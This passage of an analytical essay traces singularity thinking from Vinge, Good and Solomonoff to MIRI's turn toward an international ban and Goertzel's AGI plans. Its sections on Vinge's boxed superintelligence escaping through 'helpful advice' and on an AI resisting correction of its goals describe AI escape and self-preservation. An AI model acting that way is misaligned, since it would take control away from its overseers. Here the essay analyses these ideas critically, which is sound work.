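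The analogy is weak because biologists know embryos develop reliably from watching a great many of them, whereas we have seen only one technological civilization and are in the middle of its history. Sandberg asks whether similar circumstances lead great transitions to similar or different forms of organization, and the analogy depends on the answer. Smart can point to cases in which the same solution evolved more than once, such as the eyes of squid and humans. But as far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have built a computer, and we can't distinguish development from luck with a single case. Anyone who wrongly trusts Smart's view will neglect dangers that people could have prevented.

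## Vinge and the limit of prediction

Kurzweil and Smart think that people can foresee the singularity at least in outline, but Vernor Vinge came to the subject because he found that he couldn't foresee it. The obituary *A tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) traces his interest in enhanced minds to "Bookworm, Run!", a story he wrote in 1962 as a high school senior, in which experimenters boost a chimpanzee's intelligence. Vinge also tried to publish a story about a superintelligent human, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

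Vinge came to see Campbell's point. *True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998) quotes a remark from Vinge's 1987 story collection, in which he says that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers faced this problem whenever they considered minds greater than their own.

In a 1983 *Omni* article, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". In the same passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he complained that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for readers to understand the story. In a 2001 interview, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had reasoned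 that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable".

### The essay of 1993

Vinge set out the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly afterward. Vinge sees four routes:

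- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the first three could all fail together because, by his own account, they depend largely on better hardware. He based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years.

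Vinge expected smarter minds to speed up progress and to create still smarter minds, as Good had argued. He added that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the world itself has to test each change, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers that ran such tests far faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He suggested that the posthuman era might begin within a month or two of the first awakening, or even a day or two.

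Vinge thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, but he expected slower signs in the preceding decades. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work until only a small elite did anything truly productive, and long-predicted technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing in the mid-1960s, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination. He also expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press until hardware matched the power of the brain, but this is weak evidence either way because they would get the same press if they were right.

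Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, even if every government were terrified of the result. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He did not consider whether frightened governments might inspect one another's laboratories, which would weaken his argument considerably.

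Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. The nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, one minute for the masters gives the prisoner almost two years to think. Vinge had little doubt that, within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought that building rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would work no better, because rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals.

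The prisoner in this example only thinks faster than a human, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would also think better. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might think for the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching any human insight.

### What a weak chess player can predict

The strong claim of Vinge's school is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do. In the 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess, where a person must play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

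The premise about chess is sound, because anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play those moves and be as good as Deep Blue. But the conclusion about the future does not follow, because an outcome can be predictable even when the moves leading to it are not. A beginner who cannot guess any of a champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a club player. Under the Elo system, the standard way of rating chess players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 percent of the available points, and a player rated 1,200 points above should win about 99.9 percent. A wider gap in skill therefore makes the result easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the moves harder to foresee.

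Vinge himself reasons this way about the prisoner. He does not know what the helpful advice would be, but he is confident that the prisoner will get out.

Someone on Vinge's side could answer that both forecasts depend on knowing the goal, since we know that a champion is trying to give checkmate and that a prisoner wants to be free. If the champion were trying to lose, the same skill would make a loss likely. A forecaster who knows only that a superintelligence is extremely capable can conclude that it will probably get what it wants, which rules out almost nothing. This is a good reply, but it abandons the claim that only an equally smart mind could make the prediction. A person of ordinary intelligence who somehow learned the goal could foresee a great deal.

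Vinge has another reason for doubting prediction, which the chess example does not address. In the 1993 essay, he expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Even a forecaster who knew what a mind wanted might not know which minds would exist later. Vinge thinks our ideas of good and evil may not fit such a world, because they assume isolated minds that stay much the same. On immortality, he writes that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little in common with the person it began as.

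### Hanson's symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998, he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list from September 6 to 20.

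Hanson himself objected to the word "unknowable". Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans can think abstractly and have already learned a good deal about minds in general. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He complained that Vinge's word had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

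Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He offered the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though his intuition still favored the stronger claim. He also increasingly found a tamer picture of superhumanity plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on.

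In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list, Hanson said that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point, then turned to timing. So when Yudkowsky described the strong claim in 2007, Vinge, the only advocate he listed for the school, had already conceded that he could not prove it.

Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, disagreed with Vinge about how fast the transition would be. A superintelligence would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money, and work with slower people and organizations, so More expected a surge of progress spread over years or decades. His argument is stronger for work that requires factories or laboratories than for software that improves other software. Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer".

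Bostrom's objection matters most for what Singularitarians should do. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell how present choices will affect it, so nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Bostrom thought people could know quite a lot, because humans would create the first superintelligences. Unless someone made a serious mistake, these minds would have their creators' values and the power to shape the world to fit them. This answers the point about goals if builders can reliably give a mind the goals they intend, and Yudkowsky later devoted much of his work to that problem.

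### If the singularity never comes

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. He had considered the possibility since at least the 1993 essay. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly difficult design work. People would have some very powerful machines, but no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

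By 1998 he considered software the likelier obstacle. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible performance of software, S, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

S = c log H

Here c is a constant. If H starts at 1,000, raising it to a million doubles S, but doubling S again requires raising H to a trillion. If H doubles every two years, S rises by the same amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware yields only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. But when he ranked the possible futures for the mailing list that September, he put a very fast takeoff first, followed by a world in which engineers never learn to manage complexity.

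Vinge thought repeated failures of large software projects would suggest that Murphy's Counterpoint was right, but he expected some failures anyway. He thought programming methods would be a better guide. If engineers kept specifying exactly what each system should do, he would bet against a singularity. He would see a strong sign that one was coming if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, so that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described as animals. Engineers now train large neural networks on data and often cannot explain the results, which is close to what he had in mind, although it happened later than he suggested.

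### Preparing without a forecast

In the 1993 essay, Vinge compares the singularity to an avalanche. Small things can trigger even the largest avalanche, so the people who start the singularity have some freedom to choose its initial conditions. He adds that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

Vinge's 1998 replies suggest what a bad start would look like. He imagines two countries with military superintelligence programs, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this could cause human extinction, so one way to prepare is to prevent such a race. Another is to favor routes that keep people involved. He had hoped amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building separate machines, but could not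 convince himself that it would.

Vinge also recommended watching for signs that would help people judge which future they were heading for. He added a new sign to his earlier ones, which was that the best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers, presumably because machines were doing the work. He did not say what people should do when a sign appeared. It would be hard for him to recommend delay, because he thought bans only hand the lead to others.

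All of this preparation assumes that we can know something about what follows the singularity. Avoiding an arms race only makes sense if some ways of beginning are more likely than others to end in extinction. Only Vinge's milder claim allows for such knowledge. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* takes his view to imply that what comes afterward is "almost not worth thinking about". But Vinge told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was slow.

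The milder claim, that the future will be harder to understand, is still too vague to support a plan. It leaves open which parts of the future will be harder to understand, so it is no help in deciding how to divide money between AI and brain interfaces. During the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model. Hanson eventually gave up on keeping the discussion focused and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

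Vinge may have been wary of a plan in any case. He felt a strong emotional pull toward Yudkowsky's argument that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. But he noticed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true. He advised people to watch events as they unfolded.

This limit on prediction is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim in the *Principles* that different beliefs about the singularity should lead to much the same actions. One of his four believers thinks it is pointless to predict what comes after the singularity, yet Yudkowsky expects her to divide her effort as the others do. The others can ask which projects would bring about the world they hope for. She can copy their choices, but if they disagree about whether to fund AI or brain interfaces, her view of the singularity gives her no reason to prefer one over the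 other.

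## The intelligence explosion, from hastening superintelligence to opposing it

Vinge's expectation that smarter minds would build still smarter ones came from I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing. Good gave premises for it, so people can check where it might fail. The people who took the idea most seriously have since reversed their plans. The institute that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to bring about superintelligence now asks governments to forbid it.

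### Good's argument and its condition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine would be better at it than its builders and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, leaving human intelligence far behind.

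Hardly anyone disputes that designing machines is intellectual work, but Good's premise that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine is more open to doubt. He thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, but no one did. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), traces part of this confidence to neural networks. IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns, and he came to think such networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make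 it ultraintelligent for twice the money.

The most troublesome premise is one he didn't state. He assumed that the improvement from each machine to the next wouldn't keep shrinking, but it may.

Good also attached a condition that writers often leave out, as Sandberg and Yudkowsky do when they quote the passage. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because Good expected people to need the machine's help in controlling it, but they could trust that help only if the machine was already on their side. Vinge's example of a prisoner who gives his captors helpful advice that sets him free shows what could go wrong.

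### Did Good change his mind?

The 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat reports that in 1998 Good wrote a short third-person biography of himself for a computing award, in which he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

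The report that Good changed his mind depends on one document, a biography that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat thinks that only Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good's death in 2009. Before she found it, she had also told him that Good had changed his mind, which is some independent support. Otherwise, readers have only Barrat's transcription, but it is specific and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

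Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is a little too strong. Good had already written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1998 he still believed in the explosion but had stopped expecting people to avoid the danger.

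### When feedback explodes and when it fizzles

Suppose engineers make one improvement to an AI system, and each improvement enables the system to find, on average, k more of the same size. The next round contains k improvements, the one after that k², and so on. The table shows the total gain, counting the original improvement as 1.

| Rounds after the first | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
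| 10 | 6.9 | 11 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 51 | 1,281 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 101 | about 152,000 |

With k = 0.9, the total approaches a limit of 10, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Every machine is better than the one before it, as Good said, but there is no explosion. With k = 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first is about 117 times as large as the first.

The table doesn't show how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, to show how much this matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It was slow because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled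 every tenth of a second.

An AI system that rewrites its own software corresponds to the prompt neutrons, and one that has to wait for a new chip factory to the late ones. Yudkowsky expects rapid self-improvement. He contrasts it with a "fizzle", in which k is below 1, and with a slower "combustion" spread over the world economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. He says that nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate k as Fermi did for neutrons.

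### Solomonoff's date for infinity

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, was one of the first people to put the feedback into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagines machines with roughly human ability at computer science. Their owners buy more of them every year, and the machines help make computers cheaper.

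The model has two variables. The size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both start at 1:

c′ = Rx

(ln x)′ = Ac

R is the rate of spending on AI. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, the growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that humans alone would double x every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

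To combine the equations, differentiate the first to get c″ = Rx′. Since x′ = Acx and Rx = c′, this becomes c″ = Acc′. Integrating, with c = 1 and c′ = R at the start, gives:

c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the community reaches infinity at a definite date for any positive R. Solomonoff published three of these dates and Sandberg repeated them, but integrating the equation gives slightly earlier dates.

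| R | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The small errors don't affect his point. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

Solomonoff estimated that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R = 0.1, and his model would reach infinity 11 years later.

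He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid as the date approached, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold. But nearly all of that growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but reaches a hundred times its size only about six weeks before the infinity. If the model fails even a year before the infinity, it no longer predicts hundredfold growth.

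Solomonoff also assumed that twice as many researchers would make computers improve twice as fast, however advanced the computers were. He thought this might be too cautious, since the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than two scientists can by talking. Most later critics have thought it much too generous.

### Chalmers's version and the problem of diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to reject a particular premise:

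- There will be human-level AI before long.
- If there is human-level AI, AI above the human level will follow soon after.
- If there is AI above the human level, AI far above it will follow soon after.
- Therefore, there will be AI far above the human level before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades or years, so his argument could succeed even if Vinge's transition of a day or two never happens.

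Moving from human-level AI to something more intelligent requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce superhuman children. Writing software seems extendible. Copying a human brain into a computer without understanding it might not be, although the copy could run faster.

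Getting far beyond the human level depends on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. If each generation designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is about eleven times as intelligent as the original. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the meaning of "eleven times as intelligent" is unclear, but the thesis at least rules out gains that dwindle to nothing. Chalmers considered it the most promising premise to attack. Twenty-seven authors commented on his paper for a journal's special issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

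In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't defend them well enough. In most fields, researchers make the easy discoveries first and then need more effort for each new one. If the same is true of designing minds, a smarter designer also faces a harder problem, and the difficulty may grow faster than the intelligence.

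Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a mind that puts in w units of work improves itself by only the logarithm of w. With w = 1,000, the gain is about 6.91. If the mind adds that gain to its work and tries again, the gain rises to only 6.915, an increase of a tenth of a percent, and further rounds add almost nothing.

Economists have a more general way to state the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates two effects. "Fishing out" means that progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and "stepping on toes" means that researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. A standard equation includes both:

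A′/A = gI^λ A^(−β)

In this equation, A is the quality of AI software, I is research effort and g is a constant. A value of λ below 1 represents stepping on toes, and a higher β means more fishing out. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient then provides twice as much research effort, so I is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. With β = 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13 percent, so no explosion occurs. An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, if they are weak enough.

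The history of computer chips gives some idea of how strong diminishing returns to research are. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is less of a problem for Solomonoff than it sounds, because the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before.

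In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. If each doubling takes 15 percent more work than the last, the total is still only about 4.7 years. The series converges unless each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before.

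This calculation overstates the case for an explosion, because faster thinking does not make factories or experiments run faster, and a computer with twice the power need not be twice as good at research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies another possible bottleneck, the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work themselves, one task after another, even infinitely fast machines can make research only ten times faster. A sustained explosion therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking fast enough.

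Yudkowsky's own reply to the objection draws on human evolution. If better minds became exponentially harder to produce, natural selection should have needed far longer for the later steps than for the earlier ones. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that past research was done by people whose brains stayed the same. Farmers, scientists and computer engineers could not spend their profits on larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could.

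The point about fixed brains is the stronger of the two. It gives a good reason not to extend old growth curves to new kinds of researchers, although it doesn't show how much steeper the new curve would be. Yudkowsky himself calls the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified. It suggests that no barrier lay just below the human level, but an AI would have to improve from that level upward. Also, much of the difference between modern people and early *Homo sapiens* comes from accumulated culture, which no individual brain produced.

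Neither side has a decisive measurement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that returns to software research may be high enough for an intelligence explosion but calls the evidence "not conclusive".

### "As fast as possible"

Despite this uncertainty, Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* in 2000 that humanity's best chance of survival "lies in creating the Singularity as fast as possible". The Singularity Institute, founded that year with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, planned to write a seed AI itself.

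He gave several reasons for speed. He thought superintelligence was a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species, so somebody would create it within the next thousand years whatever the safeguards. He also thought nanotechnology threatened a planetwide war. In his view, people could choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first, and he preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience".

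Yudkowsky also opposed waiting because about 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until the singularity. That daily figure amounts to about 55 million deaths a year, or 0.9 percent of the world's population in 2000. Counting only people already alive, and assuming superintelligence would end death, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky thought delay would not lower the risk at all, because it "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species", and on that assumption it would only add deaths.

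His principle of Nonsuppression went further and opposed banning even the technology he feared most. The truce between supporters of AI and supporters of nanotechnology was one reason, since each camp could otherwise sabotage the other until less farsighted people took over. He had three more:

- A ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He favored stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought that refusing to develop them could have handed victory to Hitler or Stalin.
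- Fear spreads. A politician persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon move on to AI and brain interfaces.
- People are too ignorant and too biased to trust themselves to choose which technologies to suppress. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for AI hardware.

He allowed Singularitarians to argue against a technology and to fight back against a project that attacked theirs, but not to start a campaign of coercion.

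Most of these arguments would still have some force if superintelligence were dangerous by default, but the case for hurrying would not, because it assumes that a superintelligence is safer to have first than a superweapon.

### Friendly AI and the question of whose values

By 2001 Yudkowsky was less sure of this. In that year's revision of the *Principles*, he recalled that he had once been certain a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to humans. The institute published his *Creating Friendly AI* the same year. "Friendly AI" was his term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humans.

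The main difficulty is that a mind has a reason to protect whatever goals it already has. If programmers tell an AI to maximize some quantity and later notice a mistake, the AI will resist correction because it will calculate that a corrected version of itself would produce less of that quantity. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what it ought to want, and treat the programmers' statements as evidence. Correction would then give the AI useful information.

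He gave up the premise that intelligence would lead to good goals without special effort. He kept the rest of the plan, including the race against nanotechnology and the expectation that his institute would build the AI.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addressed what the goals should be. Yudkowsky had come to think that no group of programmers knew human values well enough to write them down, or had the right to impose their own list. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and that it should act only where those wishes agreed.

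In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and cares about Fred's wishes might hand him box B. The proposal would do the same for all of humanity, where what people ask for could differ enormously from what they would want on reflection. Yudkowsky also hoped it would give people less reason to fight over who built the machine, because the result would be the same whoever built it. That works only if people trust the builders to carry out the plan. It also requires that enough of humanity's reflective wishes agree, which he did not show.

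Here he abandoned the idea that programmers could supply the content of good goals, but he still assumed a small team could put the right goals into a machine once it knew what they were. The emphasis on speed was fading. In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that his earlier plans could have destroyed the world, and that nobody should go ahead without positive knowledge that it was safe. The institute's stated aim changed accordingly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes it as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

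The institute's account of the intelligence explosion changed much less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the institute, still described a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity.

### From building it to banning it

For most of the next decade the institute, by then renamed, worked on the mathematics of reliable goals, trying to understand how an agent could rewrite itself without changing them. By the end of 2020 it had acknowledged that its main research program had not produced the results it hoped for. Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress with large neural networks, whose goals nobody could read or write directly.

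In 2023 Yudkowsky argued publicly that a six-month pause in AI development would be far too short, and the institute appointed new leaders. In its strategy statement of January 2024, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now thought that research on controlling superintelligence was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In a document on communications published in May 2024, it set the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide.

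This time it stopped believing that the problem could be solved before somebody built the machine, but it had not decided that the problem was insoluble.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), written with the institute's president, Nate Soares, presents the case to a general audience. The claim in its title is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding.

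Their argument starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, without knowing what the numbers do, so they select for behavior and never specify what the system wants. Evolution similarly favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence would probably want something related to its training but strange, and fully satisfying that want would not involve keeping humans alive. It would be capable enough to win any conflict. Engineers could not learn by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious failure.

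The sweetener example shows that training can miss its target, but not how far a trained system will miss, and most humans still like food. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue that small errors in a mind's goals become fatal when the mind is powerful enough to remake the world. Their point about having only one attempt also depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, with k only just above 1, people may get to study many nearly dangerous systems before they face a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those earlier systems would be unable to take over, and that success with them would be little evidence about a system that could. This worry is reasonable, but the earlier evidence would still have some value.

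They propose a treaty under which governments would monitor all large collections of advanced chips, possibly including those with as few as nine of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data center if diplomacy failed.

This is the kind of suppression that the *Principles* opposed. Yudkowsky still fears rogue developers, but he now thinks a ban could reach them, because frontier AI needs chips that very few factories can make and data centers that use as much electricity as a town. He had imagined that terrorists might develop nanotechnology in secret. He also used to worry that fear of technology would spread, but this matters much less to him now, since he wants people to be frightened of AI. And he once argued that nobody is wise enough to choose which technologies to suppress, but is now confident that he can identify at least one.

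Expecting extinction would not have changed Yudkowsky's mind in 2000. The *Principles* consider a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and suggest that humanity might still choose it, because dying to create "something better" was less pointless than dying of old age. To reject that choice, he also had to stop believing that humanity's successor would be better. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future shaped by goals without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, and might be a galaxy full of machinery with no one in it who enjoyed anything.

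Yudkowsky still thinks that superintelligence is possible, that it would decide what happens to humanity, and that a good one would be worth having. The institute wrote in a 2024 document that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely. Two people can therefore agree with everything Good wrote about the explosion, and even hope for the same eventual result, while one funds an AI laboratory and the other campaigns to close it.

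## Those who would build AGI soon, and those who accept being succeeded by it

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who turned to AI, knew Yudkowsky's arguments well but never stopped wanting to build AGI. In 2008 his company Novamente and the Singularity Institute jointly funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He was the institute's director of research for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed. Goertzel wants AGI soon and wants humans to survive it, but some others who look forward to AGI care much less about whether humans survive.

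### Ten years, if people really tried

Goertzel titled a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009) noted his caveat that he meant ten years if people really tried, which makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. No singularity came in 2016, but Goertzel could say that nobody had funded the effort he had in mind. Companies have since spent far more on AI than he ever could, mostly on large neural networks, while he favored combining many methods in one system with explicit goals. In Shapira's recorded debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel expects AGI by 2029.

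He wants to make AGI safe partly by keeping any one company or government from owning it. His company SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. According to *Безработица и голод* (2026), an interview in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he sees the international AI race as an oligopoly of data and computing power and expects the breakthrough to come from pooling experts and servers around the world.

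Openness protects people from a tyrant with a monopoly on AGI, but it also gives AGI to everyone else. Goertzel has said he worries far more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about machines running out of control. If a thousand groups each had a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years. Openness is therefore a good safeguard only if the many well-meaning users can stop the few dangerous ones in time.

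Goertzel also wants people to raise an AGI rather than program its values. He thinks humans grasp their values mainly through practice and empathy and could not write them down precisely, so a machine should learn them by living among people, perhaps as a virtual pet or a robot child. But a child is born with a brain that evolved to learn from other humans. A machine without such a brain might learn which behavior people approve of without coming to care about the people themselves.

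### The "Scary Idea"

By 2010 supporters of the Singularity Institute were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everyone. He replied in an essay carried by IEET, the website of a think tank on emerging technology. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear published argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

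- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself massively while humans have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect humans' right to exist, unless its design was provably friendly from the start.

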